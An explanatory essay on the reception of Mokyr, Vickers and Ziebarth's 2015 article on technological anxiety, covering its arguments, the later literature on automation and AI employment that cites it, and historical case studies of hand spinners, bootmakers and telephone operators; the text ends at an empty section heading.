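# How "The History of Technological Anxiety" (2015) has been used in debates about AI and jobs

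## What the 2015 article argued

In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) surveyed economists' arguments since the eighteenth century about whether machines leave people without work, and asked whether today's fears differ from the earlier ones. They judged it very unlikely that technology would cause lasting mass unemployment, though they expected technological change to be painful for some workers.

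Joel Mokyr is an economic historian at Northwestern University. He received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying what sustained growth through technological progress requires (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025). Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth earned their doctorates at Northwestern. In 2015, Vickers was an assistant professor at Auburn University and Ziebarth was an assistant professor at the University of Iowa.

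The article appeared in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, a free quarterly published since 1987 to bridge the gap between the business press and academic journals. According to its *Editorial Policy*, the editors solicit most articles and do not publish highly mathematical papers or narrow research papers. The article is therefore a long essay on other people's research, with no new data or model. The journal's managing editor introduced it on his blog, Conversable Economist (2015), along with two companion pieces from the same issue, in which the labor economist David Autor explained why automation had left so many jobs in place and the roboticist Gill Pratt explained why robots might soon improve very fast.

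### Robots and a slow recovery

The American economy had recovered slowly from the 2007–2009 recession, and economists were debating two opposing, pessimistic explanations. One was secular stagnation, the idea that growth had slowed for the long term, which Alvin Hansen had proposed during the Great Depression. The other was that machines were putting people out of work. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, took both seriously.

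In *Economic Possibilities for Our Children*, Summers (2014) recalled learning as a student in the 1970s that only foolish people thought automation would end work, but he was no longer so certain. About one in twenty American men aged 25 to 54 were not working in the 1950s and 1960s, and he extrapolated that the figure would reach between one in seven and one in six within a decade. He also modified economists' usual formula for output, Y = F(K, L), in which K is capital, L is labor, and more capital raises wages. In his version, Y = F(βK, L + λ(1 − β)K), a share β of capital works in the ordinary way, and each unit of the rest does the work of λ units of labor. Shifting capital into the second use raises output, lowers wages, and gives the owners of capital a larger share of income.

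Autor organized a symposium on the question in February 2014. The announcement for AAAS's *Will the Workplace of Tomorrow Have Any Workers?* (2014) noted that economists had long derided the fear of technological unemployment, but that this consensus had begun to erode. But a year later, the Roosevelt Institute's *The One Where Larry Summers Demolished the Robots and Skills Arguments* (2015) called the robot story a "hysteria" that had gained ground during the sluggish recovery, and reported that Autor and Summers had both just attacked it on a panel.

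For Mokyr and colleagues none of this was surprising, since worries about technology have often surfaced when growth was weak.

### Three anxieties

"The History of Technological Anxiety" describes three fears people have had about technology. The first is that machines will take over so much labor that workers lose jobs or wages. The second is that technology will have bad moral effects, either by degrading work or by abolishing it. The third is that technology will stop improving.

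The moral worry about technology and work has reversed over two centuries. Adam Smith warned in 1776 that a life spent on a few simple operations makes a man stupid, and Marx held that factory labor alienated workers from themselves and from one another. Early factory owners used fines and locked gates to impose set hours on workers who had been free to come and go. By the twentieth century the greater fear was of having no work at all, as in Kurt Vonnegut's 1952 novel *Player Piano*. Mokyr and colleagues are fairly relaxed about that prospect. They point out that landed classes lived for centuries without jobs, so the work ethic may be a product of culture, and that modern technology has made good leisure cheap. They worry more about how leisure is distributed. Between 1965 and 2003, weekly leisure rose by almost ten hours for Americans without a high school education and by less than one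 hour for college graduates.

The fear that little is left to invent is also old. The physicist Albert Michelson wrote in 1903 that scientists had already discovered all of the more important laws of physics, and John Stuart Mill had earlier described a coming "stationary state" of capital and population. The economists Robert Gordon and Tyler Cowen made similar arguments around 2010. The article argues in response that old technologies keep creating problems that need new ones, such as bacteria that resist the first antibiotics, and that competition keeps pushing firms and nations to innovate. Researchers also have much better tools. The cost of sequencing a human genome, for example, had fallen from $3 billion to about $5,000 by 2013.

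### Ricardo and the machinery question

The article's argument about technological unemployment is the part most relevant to AI. Keynes (1930) gave the classic definition of the term in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, where he described it as unemployment that arises when people discover ways of saving labor faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it was a temporary phase.

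David Ricardo was the most famous economist to fear something worse. In 1821, he added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to announce that he had changed his mind. He had believed that labor-saving machines benefited everyone, but now he thought they were often "very injurious" to workers, and he gave a numerical example.

A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and equipment and £13,000 pays each year's wages. The workers produce goods worth £15,000 a year, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half of the workers build a machine instead. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He is as rich as before, but after taking his usual £2,000 he has £5,500 for next year's wages instead of £13,000, and the workers whom the missing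 £7,500 supported lose their jobs.

Mokyr and colleagues trace this result to Ricardo's "wage-fund" theory, in which capital spent on machines comes out of the fund that pays workers. They add that he considered the case restrictive. In the same chapter, Ricardo wrote that inventions come gradually and mostly absorb new savings, that the extra income from machinery would in time restore the demand for labor, and that a country that discouraged machines would only drive its capital abroad.

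Other writers of the period were similarly divided. In 1772 Thomas Mortimer wrote that he wished never to see machines such as saw mills, because they would put thousands of people out of useful work. Sir James Steuart had argued in 1767 that a machine would cause unemployment only if it was introduced very suddenly, and that even then the harm would be temporary while the gain in productivity would last. By the early twentieth century most economists held a view close to Steuart's.

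After describing these fears, Mokyr and colleagues distinguish between the claim that machines could cause unemployment and the claim that they did so on a large scale. They conclude that machines did not cause large-scale unemployment during the Industrial Revolution, though some other historians dispute this. For direct support they cite Mokyr's own 2002 book, *The Gifts of Athena*, and they also offer indirect evidence.

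"The History of Technological Anxiety" argues that machine-breakers had mixed motives. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery between 1811 and 1816, are the usual symbol of resistance to automation. In Nottingham, where the riots began, they complained mainly about low pay and working practices, and in Lancashire the machines seem to have been a convenient target in a dispute with employers. In the article's account, only the wool-croppers of Yorkshire were clearly trying to slow mechanization. The Captain Swing rioters of 1830–32 also had mixed motives, and were as angry about cheap Irish labor as about threshing machines.

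Another sign that machines had not caused a shortage of work is that working-class leaders complained of long hours in the factories. Economists outside the Marxist tradition largely dropped the "machinery question" in the late nineteenth century, when living standards were clearly rising. The question came back with the mass unemployment of the 1930s. Ewan Clague, an American labor economist, predicted in 1935 that industry would go on displacing workers faster than it reabsorbed them. In their summary of the article for the LSE Business Review, Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth note that such worries faded again once growth returned.

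### Why the work did not run out

Mokyr and colleagues give three reasons why machinery did not impoverish workers in the long run. The simplest is that early nineteenth-century machines could do only a limited number of the things people do.

The machines also raised the demand for complementary labor, meaning work that becomes more valuable when machines do the tasks around it. Factories needed mechanics and supervisors, and firms of unprecedented size needed accountants. According to Conversable Economist, Autor's companion article explains this with a model in which one failed step ruins the whole product. If most of the steps are unreliable, doing the last one well matters little. Once machines make the other steps dependable, the quality of that last human step decides whether the product works, so it is worth paying more for. Autor adds that if many people can easily move into the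 complementary job, their competition holds its wages down.

Mokyr and colleagues consider product innovation the most important reason. Process innovation, such as the power loom, reduces the labor needed to make an existing good, while product innovation creates a new good and sometimes a whole new industry. The children of ruined handloom weavers could become engineers or telegraph operators as well as cotton mill workers. Economists of the time missed this almost entirely. In their LSE summary, Mokyr and colleagues say that many present-day forecasts of unemployment repeat the mistake by considering only process innovation.

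### What the transition cost

The article is reassuring about the number of jobs over the long run but much more pessimistic about wages and the fate of particular trades. Mokyr and colleagues write that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with the productivity of the Industrial Revolution, and they add Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. The economic historian Charles Feinstein, whom they cite, estimated that British wages rose by less than 30 percent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s. Another historian, Hans-Joachim Voth, concluded that workers achieved such gains by working longer and more intense hours in more dangerous workplaces.

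People who worked at home or in small workshops fared worst. After 1815, factories quite rapidly drove handloom weavers and frame knitters out of business. The real incomes of most domestic workers and independent artisans fell while factory wages rose. The article describes this as "by and large a one-generation affair", and notes that emigration to North America became more of an option after 1840.

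The article cites an earlier draft of a study by two of its co-authors, Vickers and Ziebarth (2016). *Economic Development and the Demographics of Criminals in Victorian England* examines felony trials in London from 1835 to 1913. The average age of offenders rose by more than longer lives or changes in the courts' jurisdiction could explain, and it rose more for crimes of gain than for crimes of violence. Vickers and Ziebarth argue that industrialization left older workers with skills that no longer suited the technology, which forced some of them into crime. Data from the rest of England and Wales fit this pattern, since the more urban and industrial areas had older criminals and disproportionately many from artisan trades.

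### Robots and comparative advantage

Mokyr and colleagues begin their discussion of the future by conceding that it seems "frighteningly plausible that this time will be different" and that technology will dislocate large sections of the labor market. They write that the machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced strength and dexterity but could not reason, read, hear or make snap decisions. If AI and robotics continued on their trend, they argue, future machines would do these things, at least in certain contexts and to a certain extent. They cite a theoretical model by Jeffrey Sachs and colleagues in which robots that fully substitute for labor can reduce consumption, at least for a time. They also note that Jeremy Rifkin made similar predictions in 1995, when he quoted with approval a union leader who expected that only 2 percent of the world's workers would be needed within thirty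 years.

"The History of Technological Anxiety" presents a fall in the total amount of work as a minor concern. Annual hours per worker in the rich Western economies had already fallen from about 2,950 in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998, and Keynes had looked forward to a fifteen-hour week. The article treats the distribution of work as a more serious problem. Automation was removing middle-skill jobs in factories and offices, and the people who lost them were competing for lower-skill ones. In March 2015, the US unemployment rate was 6.0 percent for people whose education ended with high school and 3.5 percent for those with a bachelor's degree.

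"The History of Technological Anxiety" still predicts that most people will have work, based on the law of comparative advantage. A producer has an absolute advantage in a good if it can make more of it than another producer with the same input. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other goods to make it. A producer can have one advantage without the other, as in an example by the nineteenth-century economist James Mill, reprinted in Econlib's *Comparative Advantage*. Poland can make a certain quantity of cloth with 100 days' labor and a certain quantity of corn with another 100. England needs 150 days for the same cloth and 200 for the same corn, so Poland is better at both. But England gives up only three quarters of that quantity of corn to make the cloth (150 days out of 200), while Poland gives up all of it. England therefore has the comparative advantage in cloth, and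 both countries gain if England makes cloth, Poland grows corn, and they trade.

It follows that nobody can have a comparative advantage in everything. The economist Donald Boudreaux (2018) shows why with two islanders. Suppose Ann becomes so good at gathering bananas that she gives up only a quarter of a fish for each one. She then gives up four bananas for each fish she catches. Bob gives up only one banana per fish, so he now has the comparative advantage in fishing, however clumsy he is. Each person's two ratios are reciprocals, so whoever gives up less fish per banana must give up more bananas per fish. If both people face the same ratio, neither has a comparative advantage.

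Mokyr and colleagues call it "nonsensical" to suggest that computers and robots will have both an absolute and a comparative advantage over humans in all activities. Robots might become better at every task, but people would keep a comparative advantage in the tasks where the robots' lead was smallest. The law of comparative advantage, they write, "strongly suggests" that most workers will still have useful tasks to perform in a far more automated economy, where at least time will still be scarce. Later critics dispute how reassuring this is if AI can do most mental work.

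"The History of Technological Anxiety" also argues that forecasters can say which existing jobs are at risk but cannot foresee the occupations of 2050 or 2080. If someone as brilliant as Ricardo could be so wrong about the demand for labor, it argues, modern economists should be careful about predicting the end of work. It concludes that the more extreme fears, of permanent technological unemployment or a widespread loss of meaning as work changes, are "highly unlikely to come to pass".

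### Policy advice

Government gave the victims of the Industrial Revolution little help, and Mokyr and colleagues think the coming transition will need more. They see a distinct possibility that the state will have to redistribute income to supplement the wages of some classes of workers. It may also have to provide more of what the philosopher John Rawls called "primary goods", in which they include food, housing, education and health care. They do not rule out redefining government's role on the scale of the New Deal or the nineteenth-century German welfare state.

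## How later writers on automation and AI have cited it

The article is Mokyr's most cited work in RePEc, a free online index of economics research. On May 3, 2026, RePEc listed 272 citations to the article, compared with 196 to his 2016 book, *A Culture of Growth*. The article had 259 in December 2025, so it was still gaining about three citations a month more than a decade after it appeared.

A copy of Mokyr and colleagues' article from about mid-2020 ends with a list of 139 works that cite it. The true number is slightly lower because some works appear twice. For example, Yixiao Zhou and Rod Tyers's study of automation and inequality in China is listed as both a 2017 working paper and a 2019 journal article. Most of the works concern automation and employment, but they come from many fields. Lucas Nunes Vieira wrote about automation anxiety among translators, Andreas Hirschi about career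 research, and Allen Flynn and colleagues about training pharmacists in informatics.

### What writers use it for

Many papers on new technology open by briefly describing earlier scares, and the article is a convenient source for this history. Esposito and Zhang (2026) begin *AI and the Two Margins of Work* with the Luddites, Keynes and the American automation commissions of the mid-twentieth century. They then cite the article and Autor's companion piece for the claim that machines displaced people from established activities while new activities formed.

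The subjects of the 139 listed works suggest several other uses, though the list does not give the reason for each citation. One use is as evidence that mass unemployment did not happen. Rostislav Kapeliushnikov's *The phantom of technological unemployment* (2019) argues that new technology changes the mix of jobs more than their number, and that fears of an explosion in unemployment are exaggerated.

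Other works that cite the paper focus on workers harmed by new technology. In *Political machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen recall that the Industrial Revolution left many British workers worse off, and that some rioted. They then compare local labor markets in the 2016 US presidential election and find that support for the Republican candidate was higher where employers had adopted more robots, after accounting for trade and offshoring. They estimate that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted Democratic if exposure to robots had not grown in the years just before the election.

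In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017), the philosopher John Danaher asks what people would do with their lives if they didn't work, leaving aside who would get the money. He thinks there are good reasons to welcome the end of work, since many jobs are bad for the people who do them. But he worries that the technology that replaced workers would spread beyond the economy and take over other activities that give life meaning. Mokyr and colleagues worry less about this.

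Many of the citing works are about growth and how to measure it. The economist Erwin Diewert wrote or co-wrote six of the 139, and he cites Vickers more often than anyone else does, according to RePEc's *Chris Vickers* profile. One of the six is *GDP-B* (2019), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis, Diewert and others. GDP largely misses the benefit people get from free services, so they ran experiments to measure how much money people would want for giving up a service such as Facebook. They calculated that counting Facebook's benefits would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. The 2015 article ends with a related prediction, that the link between measured output and human well-being will weaken further as material goods get cheaper. Gilbert Cette, who studies the slowdown in productivity, wrote or co-wrote another five of the citing works.

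The number of citations is a poor guide to how many researchers accept the article's view of jobs. Some who cite it are writing about one of the other two anxieties it discusses, and others disagree with it. The economist Brad DeLong, for example, quoted it in *Technological Progress Anxiety*, published by Equitable Growth, and replied that machines were now replacing human brains.

### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

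RePEc's page for Mokyr and colleagues' article lists the works most closely related to it, based on shared references and how often the same authors cite both. One is *The future of employment*, by Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, which first appeared in 2013. The 2015 article does not cite it, so later writers made the connection. The article also does not cite Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee or Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose work on automation often appears in the same discussions.

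Frey and Osborne estimated how many American jobs computers could do. With other machine-learning researchers, they labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not, choosing the ones they felt most sure about. They then took nine characteristics of each occupation from O*NET, a US government database of job descriptions. The nine covered three kinds of work they expected to be hard for computers: handling objects in awkward surroundings, being creative, and dealing with people. They trained a statistical model on the characteristics and labels of the 70 occupations, then used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 70 percent employed 47 percent of American workers.

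Frey and Osborne thought computers might be able to do these jobs within a decade or two. They did not count new jobs or predict that 47 percent of workers would lose theirs. Job losses would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. The estimate is also sensitive to the method. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) got 9 percent by looking at the tasks individual workers said they did, instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike.

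"The History of Technological Anxiety" is compatible with Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47 percent of US jobs are at high risk of computerization, though writers often cite the two as the optimistic and pessimistic sides of one debate. Computers could take over half of today's jobs while people moved into others, which is roughly what Mokyr and colleagues think happened before.

In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne reassessed their three obstacles to automation. They judged that language models had weakened the social obstacle for on-screen conversations, but expected people to keep valuing meetings in person. They thought the models could also do much creative work by recombining what people had already made, while physical work in cluttered surroundings was still difficult to automate.

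Frey and Osborne also changed their view of the likely harm. Because generative AI helps less skilled people do jobs such as writing, they expected more competition and lower pay in those jobs, and less outright replacement. They compared this to the arrival of Uber, which let many more people compete with taxi drivers. Such a fall in pay would not contradict the 2015 article, because its reassurance is about jobs, not wages.

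### Brynjolfsson and McAfee

In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued that computers were doing for mental work what the steam engine had done for physical work. They expected great gains in wealth (the "bounty") and growing differences in income (the "spread"). They thought people with the right skills would do very well, but that computers could do the work of people with ordinary skills for less.

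They took technological unemployment seriously and discussed three ways it could come about. People might not buy much more of a product when it became cheaper, so higher productivity would mean fewer workers. Technology might change faster than people could retrain. Or pay for some kinds of work might fall below what anyone could live on. Mokyr and colleagues accept something like the second as a cost of transition. The third challenges them more, because comparative advantage implies that people will have useful tasks, but not that those tasks will pay enough to live on.

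### Displacement and reinstatement

Acemoglu and Restrepo model production as a range of tasks to explain why automation has sometimes been good for workers and sometimes bad. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, which they call displacement. Reinstatement is their term for the creation of new tasks in which people have a comparative advantage.

In the simplest version, firms spend the same amount on every task, so labor's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do. If that share is s, output is Y and the number of workers is L, the wage is

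w = s × Y / L.

Automation reduces the share of tasks people do but raises output. Suppose people do 60 percent of tasks and machines take over a tenth of those, leaving 54 percent. Wages then fall unless output rises by more than 11 percent. Machines that are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace will not raise output that much, so automation that saves little money can be worse for workers than automation that saves a lot. New tasks for people raise their share again. If it returns to 60 percent, workers get their full share of the higher output.

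The model describes in general terms what the 2015 article says about new occupations in the nineteenth century. It doesn't guarantee a good outcome for workers, because new tasks need not arrive as fast as machines take over old ones. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the displacement of workers by machines and their reinstatement through new tasks almost canceled out in the United States between 1947 and 1987, but that displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed over the next thirty years.

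Esposito and Zhang cite the 2015 article for the history and Acemoglu and Restrepo for the mechanism. To show how large reinstatement has been, they report an estimate by Autor and colleagues that roughly 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Estimates conflict on whether new work is appearing faster or slower than it used to. In Autor and colleagues' data, the share of labor in job titles added during the previous decade rose from 3.8 percent in 1990 to 11.4 percent in 2000. Another economist, Jeffrey Lin, used different catalogs of job titles and found that the share fell from 8.2 to 4.4 percent over the same period.

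Acemoglu and Restrepo do not seem to have drawn on the article. Neither is an author of any of the 139 listed works, although the list may have gaps and stops in 2020. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have since written a darker account of the Industrial Revolution than Mokyr and colleagues did.

### After ChatGPT

Recent writers on AI still cite the article for the history of anxiety, but some move quickly to the people who lost out. In *What is Work For?* (2026), Julian Jacobs, a political scientist at Oxford and Google DeepMind, cites it for the observation that new technology has consistently made people anxious about their jobs. He adds that jobs have persisted, and that social scientists often dismissed the fear as the "Luddite fallacy". He then turns to research showing that technology has divided workers into winners and losers. Labor's share of national income has fallen, and many people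 in routine middle-skill jobs have had stagnant wages.

Jacobs's own subject is what people would lose besides their pay. He starts from a simple model of the income T that would persuade someone to give up a job:

T = M + (N₁ − N₀) / α.

Here M is the person's pay, N₁ is the value of the job apart from the pay, N₀ is the value of the same things outside work, and α is the value of an extra unit of income. Replacing lost wages in full (M) would compensate someone who works only for money, but someone who would miss the purpose or companionship of work would need more.

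Jacobs tested this with a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. The polling organization More in Common ran it, with support from Google DeepMind. Among the 6,224 workers he could classify, 33 percent valued their work mainly for its own sake, 26 percent for pay and benefits, 23 percent for community and 17 percent for status. The figure for pay may be too low, because about 2,000 people gave equal top scores to two or three motives, and his rule for breaking ties usually favored the other motives over pay.

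Most respondents said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. The median worker who valued the job for its own sake wanted 80 percent of salary to leave, compared with 70 percent for those who worked mainly for pay. The gap shrank to about two percentage points when Jacobs controlled for income, occupation and other differences, or five or six when he also accounted for people who refused every offer. Status-driven workers wanted only 60 percent, contrary to his prediction, and more than half of them said they would start a business or look for another job.

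These results bear on the 2015 article's claim that a widespread loss of meaning is highly unlikely. Mokyr and colleagues quoted the economist Edmund Phelps, who asked what could be the main hope for self-realization if not a challenging career, but they suspected that such attitudes came from culture. The survey gives them some support, since 38 percent of classified workers in the United States were motivated mainly by pay, twice the share in Denmark. But the fifth who would refuse 120 percent of their salary suggest that a sizable minority would feel a real loss. The survey also asked people to imagine leaving a job by choice, which is easier to accept than being replaced.

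The political results are weaker. Jacobs wanted to explain why people who lose work to machines often support right-wing populists even where the state compensates them. He expected those who valued work for more than money to react most strongly to AI. People who thought AI would take their own jobs were, if anything, less pessimistic about its political effects, and they were not clearly more likely to vote for populist parties. He found the pattern he expected only among people who thought AI would harm jobs across their industry.

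Writers differ in how much of the article's pessimism they repeat. Jacobs cites it only for the recurring anxiety and takes evidence about people who lost out from other authors, although the article has some of its own. Esposito and Zhang repeat more of the pessimism. They write that employment moved "often painfully", and they cite the article again when they say that the gains of the first industrial revolution came later than the machines and did not reach all workers equally. Servaas Houben's earlier summary of Mokyr and colleagues, written for the CFA Institute in 2016, also mentions short-term disruption for some workers.

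These brief mentions of pain leave out the most uncomfortable detail, that wages may have taken longer than a working lifetime to catch up with productivity. The historians Benjamin Schneider and Hillary Vipond have complained that research on automation makes shallow use of history. Mokyr and colleagues encouraged a reassuring reading themselves, writing in their summary for LSE Business Review that "these real worries about dislocations" should not distract readers unduly from two centuries of rising living standards and failed predictions of disaster.

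Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) also use history to argue about the speed of change. They expect AI to affect nearly every job, because most jobs involve some prediction and decision-making, but they infer from earlier general-purpose technologies that any disruption will take many decades. This is a stronger claim about timing than any in the 2015 article, which did not say the change would be slow.

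## Historical evidence for and against its account of the Industrial Revolution

Mokyr and colleagues' reassurance depends on the claim that machines did not cause large-scale unemployment during the Industrial Revolution. This was hard to test in 2015 because Britain had no unemployment statistics for the period and no detailed national record of occupations before the mid-nineteenth century. Historians have since found ways to test it. Some of their results support the article's view that new jobs replace old ones in the long run, but the largest case from the Industrial Revolution itself contradicts it.

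Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, present the question as a long-running debate, with Frey's book *The Technology Trap* (2019), which describes technological unemployment that devastated workers, on one side and the 2015 article on the other. They disagree with the article, arguing, "Contra Mokyr et al.", that past innovations have caused large and lasting job losses that scarred workers and their families. But they accept that technology has created at least as many jobs as it has destroyed in aggregate and over the very long run.

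They also list the article among works suggesting that technological unemployment is "an imagined risk". This overstates the article's position, since it describes the ruin of the domestic workers and predicts more dislocation.

Schneider and Vipond's complaint about shallow history applies better to popular books and policy reports than to "The History of Technological Anxiety." Many books on the future of work, including *The Second Machine Age*, include a short early chapter on history. In the usual version, people were poor for thousands of years, British inventors made goods cheap, some workers lost their jobs, and by the mid-nineteenth century most people were better off. Britain's Future of Work Commission wrote in 2017 that the past is almost always the best guide to the future, but its report covered everything since the seventeenth century in three short paragraphs. In 2019 the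 OECD judged a large fall in employment unlikely, partly because earlier technological revolutions had raised employment on balance. Schneider and Vipond think the First Industrial Revolution deserves closer study because its machines, like much of today's automation, were meant to replace labor, and because it may have displaced workers on a larger scale than anything since.

Part of the disagreement is about what "technological unemployment" means. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, examined all 153 articles in twelve leading economics journals that mention the term, and found that most definitions were brief and imprecise. Some economists mean a rise in the overall unemployment rate, while others mean that workers in one occupation lose their jobs, even if other people gain as many. The same finding can therefore confirm or refute the claim that technological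 unemployment happened, depending on the definition. It is clearer to ask separately about the total number of jobs, what happened to workers already in the trade, and wages.

### Hand spinners

Before the 1770s, women across Britain spun wool, flax and cotton into yarn by hand. Schneider (2023), in *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, estimated that spinning employed up to 20 percent of women and children by about 1770. *Past & Present* published a later version in 2026. In his summary of that version, *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, Schneider estimates that spinning employed 8 percent of the British population, or about 700,000 people. It was probably the largest source of employment outside agriculture, and women could do it in the months when farms had no work for them.

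Machines raised output per spinner more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of labor in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795. The factories needed far fewer people. By the 1851 census, the jobs the new machines had directly created employed less than 1 percent of the population, and men and boys held more than half of them. Schneider calculates that about 7.5 percent of the population would have had to find other work.

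To find out whether they did, he collected more than 2,200 observations from over 200 written sources, recording whether women in each place could get work and what kind. Three surveys matter most. The agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and found work for women widely available, with spinning in more than half of the places he described. Frederick Eden, in his 1797 study of the poor, mentioned only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. In 1834 a royal commission on the Poor Law, the system of local poor relief, received replies from 1,563 parishes. Women had little or irregular work in 34 percent of them and none at all in 14 percent. Nineteen percent reported seasonal work, including some of the parishes with little or irregular work.

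Young had not visited all the parishes that answered in 1834, so Schneider also compared the same locations at both dates. Around 1770, women could find work in all of them, and more than 40 percent had spinning work. By the 1830s, none reported spinning, half reported little or irregular work for women, and more than a fifth reported seasonal work.

Schneider's evidence shows how many parishes lacked work for women, but not how many women were unemployed. Other changes in the countryside over those sixty years could also have reduced women's work, though some parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it. Schneider also calls the case atypical, because few technologies have affected such a large occupation or raised productivity so much.

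Schneider gives three reasons why most economic historians overlooked the episode. Women often combined several kinds of work, which left fewer records than a man's single trade. Some scholars assumed that women had chosen to give up paid work for housework or leisure. And nobody tried to measure the loss because there were no statistics, although there were many written complaints. J. H. Clapham, an influential historian of the 1920s, asserted without evidence that other rural work had replaced spinning. Historians of women's work, such as Ivy Pinchbeck in 1930, were the main dissenters.

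Acemoglu and Johnson are more optimistic about what happened to the spinners. They write that cheap yarn created a boom in handloom weaving, which employed many former spinners, and that Britain had no mass unemployment in the early nineteenth century. But their own figures make it unlikely that weaving absorbed most of the spinners. The number of handloom cotton weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820, so even at its peak the trade employed about a third as many people as hand spinning once had. Weaving may well have absorbed the spinners of Lancashire, where the cotton industry was growing, while women in farming counties found no work to replace spinning.

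If Schneider is right, the article's claim about the Industrial Revolution is wrong for women. The losses began in the 1780s and lasted until at least the mid-1830s, longer than the single generation of hardship that Mokyr and colleagues describe for domestic workers. The complaints about long factory hours that they cite as indirect evidence are weak evidence here, because they came from people who had factory jobs.

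### Bootmakers and telephone operators

Historians can use later records to follow occupations, and sometimes individuals, through mechanization. English bootmaking is a good case because it mechanized while Britain was taking regular censuses. According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, about 220,000 people made boots in England in 1851, roughly one worker in thirty. In the late 1850s manufacturers began using sewing machines that could stitch boot leather, and workers using them could produce more than four times as much as those using the old methods.

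Hillary Vipond used more than 170 million individual census records from 1851 to 1911 to track jobs in the industry. Census statistics usually group people by industry, which would put a hand stitcher and a machine operator in the same category, so she sorted workers by task instead. The Economic History Society's *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain* describes her method. The total number of workers in the industry barely changed, and was still about 213,000 in 1911. But in the 2026 version of her paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, Vipond finds that 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared.

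Vipond's account of who was harmed has changed. In *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2020), she gave preliminary estimates that about 30,000 women had become technologically unemployed and that machinery and specialization had displaced 110,000 men. In 2023, Schneider and Vipond summarized a later draft, in which about 150,000 jobs were lost and 142,000 created. They reported that existing workers did not move from the old jobs into the new ones, and used this as evidence that new jobs may do little for the people who lose the old ones. In the 2026 version, existing workers rarely lost their jobs, and the artisan trade shrank because young men stopped entering it.

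Both statements can be true, since bootmakers who kept their old jobs didn't need to move into new ones. But the 2023 summary seems to describe workers being abandoned, while the 2026 version describes a fairly gentle transition, which Vipond attributes to slow adoption and continuing demand for handmade boots. The transition was less gentle for some women. The number of binders, who sewed boot uppers by hand, fell steeply after 1858, and nearly every county eventually lost 90 percent of them. Nearly half of the new jobs were in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire, so a binder elsewhere who wanted to operate a sewing machine would usually have had to move.

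The case of the bootmakers partly supports the article's argument that new jobs make up for old ones. The new jobs were in the same industry and came more from cheaper boots and a different way of making them than from new products. England's population also roughly doubled between 1851 and 1911, so bootmaking, with a constant number of workers, employed a shrinking share of the population, and other industries had to provide work for the rest. The case is also too late to show what happened during the Industrial Revolution.

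American telephone operators lost their jobs much more abruptly. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and in 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for young women. AT&T then went city by city installing equipment that let callers dial for themselves, and by 1940 exchanges serving more than half of the country had switched. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that switched with similar ones that had not yet switched. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. This removed about 2 percent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T mostly hired.

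Many women changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow them from one census to the next. They compared telephone operators with other working women of similar age and background in the same neighborhoods, and with operators in cities that kept manual switchboards. Ten years later, operators whose exchanges had been automated were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a fall of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among the women who still worked, those whose exchanges had been automated were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

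The women who came of age afterwards did much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because other jobs grew, mainly secretarial work with similar pay and restaurant work with lower pay. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries in that city. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in young women's wages, although their data cannot rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction.

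These findings fit the 2015 article closely, though Feigenbaum and Gross do not cite it. Existing operators suffered, especially older ones, while the next generation found work that their predecessors might not have expected. But in cities where the Great Depression was most severe, young women's employment fell after the switch to dialing. People may have good reason to worry more about machines when growth is weak, because a weak economy may not create replacement jobs.

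The two cases also differ in who was affected. Most working bootmakers kept their trade, but mechanization closed it to newcomers. Automating the telephone exchanges displaced women who already worked there. The most likely reason is that factories took over the boot market slowly enough for a bootmaker to reach old age in the meantime, whereas an exchange could switch to dialing overnight. Vipond told Platypus Economics that the slow pace was important in protecting older workers.

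### Weavers and wages

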